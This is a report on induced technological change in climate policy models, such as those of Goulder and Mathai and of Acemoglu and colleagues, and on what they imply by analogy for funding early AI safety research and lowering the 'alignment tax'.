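# Induced innovation as a reason for early climate abatement and early AI safety research

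## The case for early action and the terms it uses

Induced innovation is technological progress caused by a policy or a change in prices. Climate economists have asked since the 1990s what it implies for the timing of climate policy. If cutting emissions today makes later cuts cheaper, a government may have good reason to start before it has to. Some researchers now make a similar argument for artificial intelligence (AI) safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. They think early research will lower the cost of building safe systems later, when those systems are more powerful.

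The climate argument has four steps. Limiting global warming requires deep cuts in greenhouse gas emissions over the coming decades. The cost of those cuts depends on what engineers and firms know by then about solar cells, batteries, steelmaking and other technologies. That knowledge grows through laboratory research and through building and running the equipment. Early effort therefore, as well as reducing emissions directly, saves money for everyone who cuts emissions later.

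Some invented figures illustrate this extra return. Suppose a country cuts 10 million tonnes of emissions now and must cut another 1,000 million tonnes in thirty years, and experience from the early cuts lowers the cost of each later tonne by $1. The later saving is $1 billion. Economists discount future money, which means they value it less the further away it is. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, the saving is worth about $231 million today, or roughly $23 for each tonne cut early, in addition to the value of the avoided warming. If the later cuts would have become $1 a tonne cheaper without the early ones, the extra return is zero.

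### The argument for waiting

Much of the work on induced innovation answered an argument for delay. In the mid-1990s the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had illustrative paths for stabilising atmospheric carbon dioxide at 350 to 750 parts per million, but had not tried to establish whether the implied emissions were a realistic transition away from fossil fuels. Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996), in *Economic and Environmental Choices in the Stabilization of Atmospheric CO2 Concentrations*, drew new paths that took the economy into account. According to Lawrence Goulder's *Induced technological change and climate policy* (2004), they concluded that modest cuts at first and larger ones later would reach the same concentration at lower cost.

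Those who favored delaying emissions cuts gave three reasons. Discounting lowers the present value of later costs. Technology would improve in the meantime, so the same cut would take fewer resources. And power stations and factories last for decades, so it is cheaper to let many of them reach the end of their lives than to scrap them early.

Only the second of these reasons concerns technology, and there Wigley and colleagues treated progress as happening by itself. Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade replied in the same year that early cuts help make technology cheaper because firms learn by making them, so waiting for cheap technology delays its arrival. Their reply does not address discounting or long-lived equipment, so it cannot settle the question of timing alone. Neither side argued for doing nothing, and Goulder found at least some immediate cuts in every simulation study under review,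 including those that put most of the effort later.

### Where progress comes from

Abatement means cutting greenhouse gas emissions below what they would otherwise be, and the marginal abatement cost is the cost of cutting one more tonne. *Optimal climate policy under exogenous and endogenous technical change* (Coppens, Dietz and Venmans, 2024) uses a simple model in which this cost is φμ/σ. Here μ is the share of emissions cut, σ is emissions per unit of output without any cuts, and φ sets how steeply the cost rises as the cuts deepen. Better abatement technology means a lower φ, and the dispute over timing is largely about what makes φ fall.

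Exogenous technological change is progress that happens regardless of the policy under study. Coppens and colleagues give the example of lithium-ion batteries, which manufacturers developed for smartphones and which also benefited electric cars. But cars need large capacity and high peak power, and manufacturers meet those needs sooner if they produce electric cars at scale. This further progress is endogenous, meaning it depends on choices inside the model. Most real technologies improve in both ways.

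The term "induced" comes from John Hicks's *The Theory of Wages* (1932), which tried to explain why most inventions seemed to save labour and so few saved capital. Hicks observed that capital in Europe had grown faster than the labour supply for several centuries, so labour had become relatively expensive, and an expensive input encourages inventions that use less of it. He called these inventions "induced" and all others "autonomous". The same reasoning applies to climate policy. A carbon tax makes emissions expensive, which gives firms a reason to look for ways to produce with fewer of them.

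Hicks also noticed that some induced inventions are profitable only at the new prices, while others would have been profitable at the old prices too, if anyone had known of them. This difference matters for climate policy because an invention of the second kind can stay in use even if a later government repeals the tax.

In climate economics, induced technological change means the additional progress that policy causes. Goulder excludes the progress firms would make through research and experience without any climate policy. Policy can add to that progress in two ways. Through the research and development (R&D) channel, spending money or labour on research lowers costs, whether or not the technology is yet in use. Through learning-by-doing, costs fall as people use the technology and get better at making and running it. A typical estimate for young technologies is that costs fall by 20 per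 cent with each doubling of cumulative experience, so three doublings roughly halve them.

Modellers usually treat accumulated know-how as a quantity, the knowledge stock, which grows with research or use and may depreciate as skills fade and methods become outdated. They disagree about how the stock affects its own growth. If researchers find the easiest ideas first, each further improvement takes more work. If old ideas instead help produce new ones, past research in one direction makes further research in that direction more rewarding, which economists call path dependence.

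A spillover is a benefit of research that goes to another field or to someone other than the firm that paid for it. Because firms cannot capture all the value of what they discover, they tend to do less research than would be best for society. Crowding out occurs when research of one kind displaces research of another. Engineers and scientists are in limited supply, so a clean-energy programme that hires many of them makes them more expensive for everyone else to hire.

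What "early action" means depends on whether savings come through the R&D channel or learning-by-doing. With learning-by-doing, only early abatement produces the savings. With the R&D channel, early effort is also worthwhile, but "not in the form of abatement," as Coppens and colleagues put it. Firms do best to invest in research now and delay emissions cuts until the research has made them cheaper. It is therefore possible to front-load research, meaning to spend a larger share of the total near the start, while postponing abatement. In both climate policy and AI, early research and early abatement need separate arguments.

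### Two ways of judging a policy

Economists compare climate policies with integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, emissions and climate damage in one set of equations. In cost-benefit analysis, they use these models to find the policy with the lowest total discounted cost of abatement and climate damage, which includes finding how much to cut emissions. In cost-effectiveness analysis, they take a limit as given, such as a maximum temperature, and look for the cheapest way to stay within it.

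Under a fixed limit, cheaper technology mainly moves emissions cuts from one decade to another, but without a limit it is also a reason to cut more in total. Goulder and Mathai (2000), in *Optimal CO2 Abatement in the Presence of Induced Technological Change*, worked through both cases for both channels of induced progress and found that it lowers the best carbon tax. AI safety has no agreed counterpart to a temperature limit, but governments face the same choice. A government could weigh the danger of a system against the cost of making it safer, or it could set a safety standard and let developers find the cheapest way to meet it.

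### The AI version and the alignment tax

Alignment is the part of AI safety that aims to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend. The alignment tax is any extra cost, delay or lost performance of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. According to Wiktionary's entry *alignment tax*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described it in a 2019 talk as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the idea to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

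Contributors to the online forum LessWrong point out that the word "tax" can mislead, since the tax may take the form of extra working time, extra computing power or lost performance as well as money. They also describe two limits. With no tax, an aligned system can do everything an unaligned one can, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, alignment destroys all of the system's performance, so the choice is between an unaligned system and no useful system. The contributors expect the actual tax to fall somewhere between these limits.

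*Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Jan Leike, 2022) separates the performance a model loses by being aligned, the effort spent aligning it, and the time this adds before release. Leike proposed measuring the lost performance by the extra computing power needed to make up for it. If an aligned model has to produce two answers and keep the better one to match a single answer from an unaligned model, the performance tax is 100 per cent. Leike thought even 10 per cent might be prohibitive in a market where customers can easily change supplier.

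Christiano distinguished two responses to the tax. One is to pay it, which according to the EA Forum summary means persuading individual developers to bear the cost or helping groups of them coordinate to bear it together. The other is to reduce it, either by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are already easy to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. In a comment on Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019), the post that presents the talk, the researcher Rohin Shah classed part of policy work under paying the tax, as a way to improve people's ability to pay.

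Climate policy has a similar pair. A carbon tax or an emissions cap makes firms bear costs they would otherwise impose on others, while a research subsidy lowers the cost of avoiding emissions. Goulder argued for using both, because the damage from emissions and the spillovers from research are separate market failures, and correcting one does not correct the other. Safety research is like the subsidy because it reduces the safety tax, while applying today's expensive safety measures to today's systems is like abatement because it pays that tax.

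| In climate policy | In AI safety |
|---|---|
| Abatement | Applying costly safety measures |
| Marginal abatement cost | Alignment tax |
| Energy research | Safety research |
| Research that improves fossil-fuel technology | Capability research, which makes AI systems more able |
| A carbon price | Whatever rewards safety, such as law, liability or customers' demand |

The comparison between climate abatement and AI safety research only partly holds. A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same wherever it comes from, and warming in the model of Coppens and colleagues is proportional to total emissions, so a larger cut later can make up for a smaller one now. Nobody has a comparable unit for measuring alignment. If a developer leaves safety measures off one system and that system does irreversible harm, extra care with its successor will not repair the damage.

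AE Studio's *Alignment can be the clean energy of AI* (2025) argues explicitly that even where alignment adds costs at first, early investment will reduce them, just as sustained research cut the price of solar power from $100 a watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30. AE Studio does alignment research and was asking government and industry to support such work, so it had an interest in the conclusion. Jacob Steinhardt's *Building technology to drive AI governance* (2026) draws on the same history but credits growing production, which lowers costs until clean energy becomes the default. If research caused most of the price drop, the solar example supports funding AI safety research, whereas if production did, it supports putting safety measures into use while they are still expensive.

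### What the AI version has to assume

The argument applies to AI only if early safety work stays useful and lowers later costs. The work must also produce results that would not have come cheaply anyway, and it must reduce the danger more than it speeds it up.

Early safety research might not be useful, because the systems that matter most may not exist yet. Christiano was fairly optimistic about this in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019). His proposal at the time was iterated amplification, a scheme for using many copies of a weaker AI system to help train a stronger one. He thought that even if it proved not to be the answer, it would probably share subproblems with whatever became important later. Leike was more cautious about existing methods. He expected that more capable models would at some point need different techniques, and that refining the current training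 process would do little to shorten the work on them.

Useful safety research does not always lower the alignment tax. A study that uncovers a new way for alignment to fail may be valuable, but its first effect is to show that the tax is higher than people thought. The argument for early action depends on research that leaves later developers with less to do. For example, Leike reports that OpenAI cut its alignment process from about nine months to three when it reused code and data.

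The third assumption raises the same issue for AI as the dispute with Wigley and colleagues did for climate policy. Companies may develop methods for commercial reasons that safety researchers can then adopt at almost no cost, as happened with smartphone batteries. A commenter on the AE Studio post expected this to happen with techniques for training models to reason in steps. AI systems may also come to do much of the safety research themselves, so an hour of human work today might achieve little that AI could not do later for much less money. Leike, however, saw the prospect of automated alignment research as a reason to start building the tools for it as early as possible.

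The last assumption has no close parallel in energy, because improving solar panels does not improve coal plants. Safety research, however, can improve the systems it is meant to make safe. *When is AI safety research harmful*, a post on the EA Forum, raises the problem that getting AI systems to do what people want also makes them more capable. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Researchers developed it for alignment, and the leading companies adopted it largely because it made their products better. AE Studio sees this as an advantage, since a method that pays for itself needs no subsidy. But it also means that a fall in the alignment tax does not by itself show that early research has made anyone safer, because the same research may have brought more powerful systems closer.

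## Analytical climate models: early research or early abatement

The difference between early research and early abatement is easiest to see in models small enough to solve with algebra, because a reader can trace each result back to the assumption that produces it. These models leave out nearly everything about real power stations and markets, so they are a poor guide to the right level of a carbon tax.

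Much of the later discussion starts from Goulder and Mathai's *Optimal CO2 Abatement in the Presence of Induced Technological Change*, first circulated as a working paper in 1998. They modeled R&D and learning-by-doing with the same equations, so the two versions of their model differ only in where knowledge comes from. They concluded that the option of R&D is a reason to cut emissions less at the start, while learning-by-doing could be a reason to cut either more or less.

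### The planner's problem

Goulder and Mathai imagine a planner who has to keep carbon dioxide in the atmosphere below a set limit from some future date onwards, at the lowest total cost. At every moment the planner chooses an amount of abatement, A, and an amount of research, I. In the R&D version the planner adds up the following cost over all future time, after discounting, and tries to make the total as small as possible:

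C(A, H) + p(I)I

C(A, H) is the cost of cutting A tonnes when the knowledge stock is H. It rises faster and faster as A grows, because the cheapest cuts come first. More knowledge lowers both this cost and the marginal abatement cost. The second term is spending on research, where p(I) is the price of one unit. The numerical version represents crowding out in a simple way, by making this price proportional to the amount of research, so doubling research costs four times as much.

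Knowledge grows according to a second equation:

dH/dt = aH + kΨ

The left side is the speed at which knowledge grows. The term aH is exogenous progress, which continues at the rate a whatever the planner does. The term kΨ is induced progress. Ψ depends on research in the R&D version and on abatement in the learning version, with diminishing returns in both. The strength of the effect is set by k, and when k is zero, policy cannot affect technology. To study induced progress, Goulder and Mathai raise k above zero and see how the best plan changes. In the learning version, the research term disappears from the costs because abatement produces knowledge without separate spending on research. Both versions have only one kind of knowledge, so they leave out the competition between clean and fossil-fuel research found in the models of Daron Acemoglu and co-authors.

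The cheapest plan has to satisfy a condition at every date. With R&D it is

C_A = τ

where C_A is the marginal abatement cost and τ is what one more tonne of emissions costs the planner, given the limit. If a government set a carbon tax equal to τ, firms would choose the planner's level of abatement on their own. The planner also spends on research until one more unit of it costs as much as the resulting knowledge is worth. The value of an extra unit of knowledge is μ (here a price, and not a share of emissions). It equals the discounted savings that the knowledge will bring later, so it is high when a lot of abatement still lies ahead.

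With learning-by-doing the condition becomes

C_A = τ + μkΨ_A

The added term is the value of what people learn from cutting the last tonne. If τ is $40 and that learning is worth $10, the planner should cut every tonne that costs $50 or less to cut.

### Why the tax falls and early cuts may shrink

If k rose from zero and the carbon tax stayed the same, firms would cut emissions at least as much as before at the start, and more later, when knowledge had made cuts cheaper. The concentration would end up below the limit, and the planner would be paying for cuts that the limit does not require, so the tax has to fall. Until the limit takes effect, the tax, τ, rises at a constant rate equal to the discount rate plus the rate at which natural processes remove carbon dioxide from the air, so a lower tax in 2060 means a tax that is lower today by the same proportion.

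The argument changes slightly when the planner weighs abatement costs against climate damage instead of meeting a concentration limit. τ is then the discounted damage from one more tonne. Cheaper technology leads to more abatement and a lower concentration, but this reduces τ only if an extra tonne does less harm at lower concentrations. The published version of *Optimal CO2 Abatement in the Presence of Induced Technological Change* adds this condition by requiring damage to be convex in the concentration.

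The effect on abatement follows from the condition C_A = τ. Differentiating it with respect to k gives

dA/dk = (dτ/dk − C_AH · dH/dk) / C_AA

The denominator is positive, because marginal costs rise with abatement. In the numerator, dτ/dk is the fall in the tax, which is a reason to abate less. C_AH is negative, because knowledge lowers the marginal cost, so the rest of the numerator is a reason to abate more. Far in the future, either part may be larger. On the first day, however, new research has not yet added to knowledge, so only the lower tax has an effect, and R&D reduces initial abatement or leaves it unchanged.

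Learning adds μΨ_A to the numerator, and this term is positive from the first day. The lower tax is a reason to cut emissions less at the start, while the value of experience is a reason to cut them more, and algebra alone cannot determine which effect is larger.

In the R&D version, the planner still begins research immediately, because knowledge that will lower later costs has value now. But most of the research need not come early. Research becomes more expensive as more of it is done at any one time, which is a reason to spread it out.

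Applied to AI, the R&D result would mean funding safety research now and delaying some expensive safety measures until they are cheaper, but only for systems whose failures developers can correct afterwards.

### A two-period example

An example with figures invented for this report shows how the effects combine. A country must cut its emissions by 10 units over two periods. Cutting A units in one period costs cA²/2, so the marginal cost is cA. At first, c is 1 in both periods, and there is no discounting. The cheapest plan makes the marginal cost equal in both periods by cutting 5 units in each, for a total cost of 25.

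If research in the first period halves c in the second, the country equalizes marginal costs by cutting 3.33 units in the first period and 6.67 in the second. Abatement then costs 16.67 in total, which is 8.33 less than without the research, so the research is worth doing at any price up to 8.33. The marginal cost, which is also the right carbon tax, falls from 5 to 3.33 in both periods. The country has to do the research early, but it cuts a third less in the first period than it would without the research.

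Most of the saving would remain without this delay. If the country did the research but still cut 5 units in each period, abatement would cost 18.75, which is 6.25 less than before.

Suppose instead that the country does no research, but each unit it cuts early lowers the later c by 0.1. Then c₂ = 1 − 0.1A₁, and the best early cut is 4.51 units. The last of these units costs 4.51. It replaces a later unit that would have cost 3.01, and the experience gained from it saves another 1.50 on the remaining later cuts. These two savings correspond to τ and μkΨ_A in the learning condition. Although experience is valuable, the country still cuts less than 5 units early because its later cuts have become so much cheaper.

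Discounting can reverse this result. Suppose later costs count for only a third as much, as they would after a little over 22 years at a discount rate of 5 per cent a year. Without learning, the country would cut 2.50 units early and 7.50 later; learning raises the early cut to 2.68 units.

Slight learning raises early abatement only if the country already planned to cut more than twice as much later as early. If each early unit lowers the later c by a small amount ε, one more early unit saves εA₂²/2 through experience. But the experience from all the early units also makes the last unit of later abatement cheaper by εA₁A₂, which weakens the case for acting early. The first effect is larger only when A₂ is more than twice A₁, as in a plan of 2.50 and 7.50 but not in a plan of 5 and 5.

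These results also depend on the baseline. When Goulder and Mathai raise k, they add induced progress to exogenous progress, so the world with induced progress also has better technology. Gerlagh, Kverndokk and Rosendahl (2007), in *Optimal Timing of Environmental Policy; Interaction Between Environmental Taxes and Innovation Externalities*, repeat an objection by Pade and Greaker that most of the difference comes from having better technology, whatever its source.

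The example supports the objection. If c₂ halved without any research, the best early cut would still be 3.33 units, the same as with research. In the learning case without discounting, c₂ falls to about 0.55. If technology reached that level whatever the country did, the best early cut would be 3.54 units, compared with 4.51 when the improvement depends on experience.

| Case | Early cut | Later cut |
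|---|---|---|
| No progress | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Research halves later costs | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| Learning lowers later costs | 4.51 | 5.49 |
| The same improvement arrives by itself | 3.54 | 6.46 |
| Later costs count one third, no progress | 2.50 | 7.50 |
| Later costs count one third, learning | 2.68 | 7.32 |

The right comparison depends on the decision. Wigley, Richels and Edmonds expected abatement to become cheaper and took this as a reason to wait. A government that shares this expectation needs to know whether the improvement depends on its own early cuts. The relevant figures are then 4.51 and 3.54, and learning is a reason to do more now. The figure of 5.00 is for a world without progress, which neither side of that dispute expected.

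The form of learning also matters. In the example, and in Goulder and Mathai's numerical version, knowledge lowers costs by a percentage, which takes the most off the most expensive units. According to *Economics of carbon-dioxide abatement under an exogenous constraint on cumulative emissions* (2018), these multiplicative models are common and lead to later abatement, while an additive form has a different effect. If each early unit took a fixed amount off the cost of every later unit, slight learning would raise early abatement whenever the country planned to cut more later than early, even if the later cut was less than twice as large. Coppens and colleagues likewise found large differences between ways of representing technical change.

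### What the numerical runs add

In their main runs, Goulder and Mathai set a limit of 550 parts per million, roughly twice the pre-industrial concentration, to be met by 2200. Goulder later reported that induced progress lowered the cost of meeting this limit by about 30 per cent. The saving was 7 per cent with a looser limit of 838 parts per million and 51 per cent with a stricter limit of 350.

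The 30 per cent is partly an assumption. Schwoon and Tol (2006), who rebuilt the model in *Optimal CO2-abatement with socio-economic inertia and induced technological change*, explain that Goulder and Mathai chose the productivity of research so that abatement costs would fall by about that much in the R&D case. How the saving changes with the limit is more informative. A stricter limit requires more abatement, so cheaper technology is worth more.

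The effect nearly disappears without a concentration limit. When the planner weighed costs against climate damage, R&D lowered abatement costs by 2.3 per cent and raised the net benefit of climate policy by 0.7 per cent. Schwoon and Tol point out that such a planner discounts the benefits of avoided warming over many decades and so accepts a rather high concentration. This leaves little abatement for better technology to make cheaper.

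Schwoon and Tol's version also shows how much the answer depends on other assumptions. They had to approximate the original path of emissions, and their savings were slightly smaller. The table gives the percentage by which each kind of induced progress lowered the discounted cost of meeting the limit.

| Assumption | Saving with R&D | Saving with learning |
|---|---|---|
| Main case, 550 parts per million | 22.5% | 35.0% |
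| Limit of 650 parts per million | 16.1% | 31.6% |
| Limit of 350 parts per million | 43.5% | 37.8% |
| No exogenous progress | 32.2% | 41.9% |
| Exogenous progress twice as fast | 15.2% | 28.9% |
| Past discoveries make new ones harder | 13.2% | 22.8% |

Learning usually saves more than R&D because learning is free in the model, while the planner has to pay for R&D. The rows on exogenous progress matter most for the wider argument, because they show that R&D is worth about twice as much when technology would otherwise stand still as when it would improve quickly. AI safety research should likewise be worth more when safety techniques would otherwise improve slowly.

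The effect on timing was much smaller than the effect on cost. In the runs with a limit, Goulder described the shift of abatement towards the future as "almost imperceptible". In the first year the planner cut about 0.8 per cent of global emissions under the limit and 0.48 per cent without one. But Schwoon and Tol wrote that learning strongly raised early abatement in nearly all the runs. Both descriptions can be true because the starting amount is small. If learning raised a first-year cut of 0.8 per cent by a quarter, the cut would still be only 1 per cent of emissions.

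The exception was the limit of 350 parts per million, where learning lowered initial abatement by about 9 per cent. This fits the rule from the two-period example. A very strict limit forces the planner to make large cuts at once, so the later cuts are too small by comparison to justify extra early abatement for the sake of experience.

The working paper described the effect on total abatement as generally small in the runs without a limit, but the published version says it can be large, especially with learning. Cheaper technology may therefore affect how much the world cuts emissions more than when it cuts them.

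### Equipment that is slow to replace

In Goulder and Mathai's model, the planner can raise abatement at any speed without extra cost. Real energy systems change slowly. Cars and refrigerators last at least ten years, much of the equipment that produces and distributes energy lasts 30 to 50, and buildings can last far longer. Long-lived equipment was one of the reasons given for delaying abatement, but it also makes a late, rapid switch expensive.

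Schwoon and Tol modeled this inertia by adding a cost of mR² for changing the level of abatement, where R is the change from one period to the next and m sets how costly rapid change is. Because this cost grows with the square of the change, one large jump costs more than several small steps that add up to the same change. Their main case used m = 30, with the other costs reset so that the total cost of meeting the limit without induced progress was the same as before. The cost of changing abatement then made up about a third of all costs over the first hundred years.

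Inertia by itself raises early abatement, since an early start makes the later climb less steep, but it does not make the whole path smooth. When Schwoon and Tol raised m from 20 to 50, initial abatement rose by about 0.3 billion tonnes of carbon a year, but abatement around 2075 was about 0.5 billion tonnes lower. The planner also discounts the costs of rapid change, so it delays some of the acceleration until late in the century.

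With inertia in the model, R&D still lowered initial abatement, but in the main case the percentage reduction was only about half as large as before. The result for learning changed more. Learning had almost no effect on abatement in the first decades and lowered it slightly from about 2025. In some runs it also reduced initial abatement, for example with a discount rate of 2.5 per cent or with stronger learning. With a limit of 450 parts per million, it did so under all the other sets of assumptions that Schwoon and Tol tried.

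Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade had not expected this result. They studied inertia without learning in 1997 and thought that including learning would further strengthen the case for early cuts. Schwoon and Tol explain why it may not. Inertia has already raised early abatement, so the country is gaining a lot of experience, and learning has diminishing returns. Cutting one more tonne early therefore adds little learning, while the option of making that cut later at a lower price remains valuable.

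Inertia has the same effect in the two-period example. Suppose again that later costs count for a third, but now include half the square of the difference between the two cuts. Without learning, the best early cut rises from 2.50 to 3.75 units. The later cut is then 6.25 units, less than twice the early one, so learning is no longer a reason for more early abatement and instead lowers the early cut slightly, to 3.71.

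Schwoon and Tol concluded that the discount rate and the limit matter most for timing, followed by inertia, while learning matters very little. Some of this follows from how they built the model. Knowledge lowers the direct cost of abatement but not the cost of changing quickly, so induced progress can reduce only part of the total cost. The model also doesn't charge the planner for choosing the first level of abatement, which they say exaggerates the model's initial cuts. They describe the evidence for the parameters that govern induced progress as weak.

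Inertia reduced the savings much less than it reduced the effect on timing. In the main case, R&D lowered total costs by 20.2 per cent with inertia and 22.5 per cent without inertia, while learning lowered them by 32.0 and 35.0 per cent. As in the two-period example, most of the gain comes from making each later tonne of abatement cheaper. The case for early research therefore does not depend on knowing precisely when to cut emissions.

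### When governments cannot pay for research directly

The R&D result also depends on which policies the government can use. Goulder and Mathai's planner chooses the best amount of research directly. A real government has to get firms to do the research, and it can match the planner's result only if it has a separate way to reward research on abatement. Gerlagh and colleagues studied what happens when it has only an emissions tax.

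They doubted that governments can easily direct money to this kind of research. Most national accounts do not record R&D as a separate activity, and abatement research is only a small part of the total. A government may subsidise research in general, but this does not steer inventors towards technologies whose value lies far in the future.

Inventors neglect such technologies because patents expire too soon. In the model, inventors sell their ideas to manufacturers of abatement equipment, who hold a patent for one period (ten years in the simulations), after which anyone may use the idea. If a firm invented something in 2030 that nobody needed until 2050, its patent would expire in 2040 and earn nothing, so the firm has no reason to invent it in 2030. An invention is profitable only if customers buy the equipment while the patent lasts. R&D therefore works much like learning-by-doing, because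 technology improves only if people use it.

The government could correct every fault in this market with three policies. It would tax emissions at the Pigouvian rate, which equals the damage done by one more tonne. It would subsidise abatement equipment, because patent holders charge too much for it. It would also subsidise or tax research, because inventors ignore the benefit of their ideas to later inventors but also make each other's research less productive. Gerlagh and colleagues proved that any research subsidy should be highest while the abatement industry is young and fall as its growth slows.

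If the emissions tax is the only policy, it has to replace the missing subsidies as well. The best tax is then always above the Pigouvian rate:

best tax ÷ Pigouvian tax = 1 + constant × (value of knowledge ÷ value of current abatement)

The ratio is high in a young industry, where current abatement is small and the knowledge is valuable for all later abatement, and it falls as the industry matures. The same formula holds for learning-by-doing, with a different constant. In the undiscounted learning case of the two-period example, an early unit of abatement saves the country a later cost of 3.01, but it is worth undertaking at a cost of up to 4.51 because of the experience it provides. If firms ignore the value of that experience to others, the early tax has to be 4.51, about one and a half times the later cost saved.

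Gerlagh and colleagues then proved that the two channels can be fully equivalent. For any R&D model in which the government has only an emissions tax, there is a learning model with the same best tax and the same path of abatement. The proof requires the two models to match in how output responds to inputs, in both the short and the long run, and in how quickly the value of knowledge declines over time. It shows that the choice between early research and early abatement depends on what a government can pay for, as well as on where knowledge comes from, but it does not establish which channel is more important in practice.

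A government or foundation that pays a university group to study AI alignment is close to the position of Goulder and Mathai's planner. Safety research inside AI companies is harder to reward separately, because the same work may serve both safety and product quality. The closest AI equivalent of an emissions tax above the Pigouvian rate is a requirement to use safety measures while they are still expensive, which would give companies a reason to find cheaper ones.

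To see how much this matters for energy, Gerlagh and colleagues simulated a gradual move away from fossil fuels. They started carbon-free energy at 0.5 per cent of fossil energy and set the strength of learning so that costs fell by roughly 15 to 20 per cent with each doubling of experience. When the government had only an emissions tax, the best initial tax was about twice the Pigouvian rate, and the ratio fell steadily over the next two centuries. Doubling the length of a patent changed the ratio little.

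They then gave the government all three policies and required it to keep total discounted climate damage the same as before. The government moved research earlier and delayed abatement, as Goulder and Mathai had found. Until about 2040, it used slightly less carbon-free energy than a government with only the tax.

That ordering depends on holding the damage fixed. When the government with all three policies could also choose how much damage to accept, it expanded carbon-free energy faster than the government with only the tax, even though its tax was lower. Direct support for research and equipment had made abatement cheaper, so more of it was worth doing. These plans differed much less from each other than from having no climate policy.

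## Models in which clean and dirty research compete

In Goulder and Mathai's model, a planner who postpones research only has less knowledge for a while. But engineers also keep improving fossil-fuel engines, turbines and drilling, so clean technology falls further behind while clean research is postponed. *The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) presents a growth model of this competition. In directed technical change, profit determines which technologies improve as well as how fast.

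### What attracts scientists

The economy in this model produces a single final good from a clean input and a dirty input, roughly non-fossil and fossil energy. Each input needs workers and machines. There is a fixed number of scientists, and in each period every scientist chooses a sector. A successful scientist improves a machine by a fixed percentage and earns the profit from it for one period. If success is equally likely in both sectors, the relative reward is

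clean profit ÷ dirty profit = (p_c/p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c/L_d) × (A_c/A_d)

where p is the price of an input, L is the number of workers producing it, A is the average quality of its machines, and α is the share of income spent on machines.

The first term, the price effect, favours the backward sector, whose product is scarce and therefore expensive. The market-size effect, L_c/L_d, favours the sector with more workers, since that sector buys more machines. The productivity effect, A_c/A_d, favours the advanced sector, because a given percentage improvement is worth more on a better machine.

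If clean machines are half as productive as dirty ones, the price effect doubles the relative reward for clean research and the productivity effect halves it. The two cancel, leaving only the effect of market size. The strength of that effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, ε, which measures how readily buyers switch between inputs. With an elasticity of 3, a 1 per cent rise in the relative price of one input lowers its relative use by about 3 per cent. If α is one third, as in the paper's calibration, clean research pays about 40 per cent as much as dirty research at an elasticity of 3, and less than 2 per cent as much at an elasticity of 10. If the elasticity is below 1, the economy needs both inputs, and scientists move to the less advanced sector.

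Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the elasticity is above 1 and that clean technology starts well behind. Without policy, every scientist then works on dirty technology, the gap widens, and the next generation of scientists has even more reason to do the same. Dirty production grows until it destroys the environment. If extraction costs rise as fuel runs out, the market for dirty machines can shrink enough that research eventually moves to the clean sector, though not always in time to prevent this.

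### When a temporary subsidy is enough

A government can redirect scientists to clean research by subsidising the profits from it. In the example with an elasticity of 3, the subsidy would have to exceed 150 per cent. Clean machines would then improve by 2 per cent a year, the growth rate in the calibration, while dirty machines would not improve. After about 36 years clean technology would catch up, and the market-size effect would start to favour it. The government could then end the subsidy, and scientists would continue to do clean research.

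Redirecting research does not always stop pollution. With α at one third, dirty production stops growing only if the elasticity is at least 1.5. A temporary subsidy then prevents disaster, provided that the environment is in good enough condition at the start. If the elasticity is between 1 and 1.5, dirty production keeps growing even after all the scientists have moved to clean research, so the government has to intervene permanently. If it is below 1, the government can avoid disaster only by halting economic growth.

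The result also changes if research makes dirty machines less polluting instead of producing clean replacements for them. Acemoglu and colleagues found that subsidies for such research must be permanent and that they slow long-run growth. Christiano's two ways of reducing the alignment tax differ in a similar way. A type of AI that is easy to align and as capable as other types could replace them and then attract research without further support, while safety measures added to existing systems may need support for as long as developers build those systems.

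### What delay costs

If the government in the example waits ten years, dirty machines become 22 per cent better and clean ones do not improve. Clean research then needs ten more years to catch up, so the subsidy ends twenty years later than it would have without the delay. The subsidy also has to be about 50 per cent larger at the start.

Delay also lengthens the period of slow growth, since scientists spend the transition improving machines that few people use yet. With a twofold gap in quality and an elasticity of 3, the paper's formula implies that the economy takes three five-year periods to grow as much as it would in one without the policy. With a fourfold gap, it takes five. At an elasticity of 10, it takes seven periods with the twofold gap and fifteen with the fourfold gap, because production relies almost entirely on the better technology until the other overtakes it.

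Acemoglu and colleagues expressed the total cost of delay, compared with acting at once, as a percentage cut in consumption in every period. They used two discount rates from a dispute in climate economics, Nicholas Stern's 0.1 per cent a year and William Nordhaus's 1.5 per cent. Both rates discount future well-being, and in a growing economy the higher one corresponds to an interest rate of about 5.5 per cent.

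| Delay | Elasticity 10, rate 0.1% | Elasticity 10, rate 1.5% | Elasticity 3, rate 0.1% | Elasticity 3, rate 1.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 8.50% | 0.69% | 2.30% | 0.04% |
| 20 years | 13.37% | 0.73% | 3.88% | 0.10% |
| 30 years | 16.49% | 0.79% | 5.52% | 0.20% |

The discount rate changes the loss from a ten-year delay by a factor of 12 at the higher elasticity and by more than 50 at the lower one. The figures also combine two kinds of delay, because the government uses neither the research subsidy nor the carbon tax while it waits. In the last column, the best policy would not move research to the clean sector until about year 50, so a 30-year delay mostly means 30 years without a carbon tax. Acemoglu and colleagues present the calibration as a simple example, not a full evaluation of climate policy.

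In the other three cases, the best policy moves all research to clean technology immediately, but production follows much more slowly. Clean inputs take 30 years to reach 90 per cent of production at an elasticity of 10, and more than a century at an elasticity of 3 with the lower discount rate. As in Goulder and Mathai's model, research comes first and most of the abatement comes later, but here the research is urgent. The subsidy also keeps the carbon tax low. At an elasticity of 10 and the higher discount rate, the tax would have to start 40 times higher if the government had no other policy.

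### Whether clean research starts from its own stock

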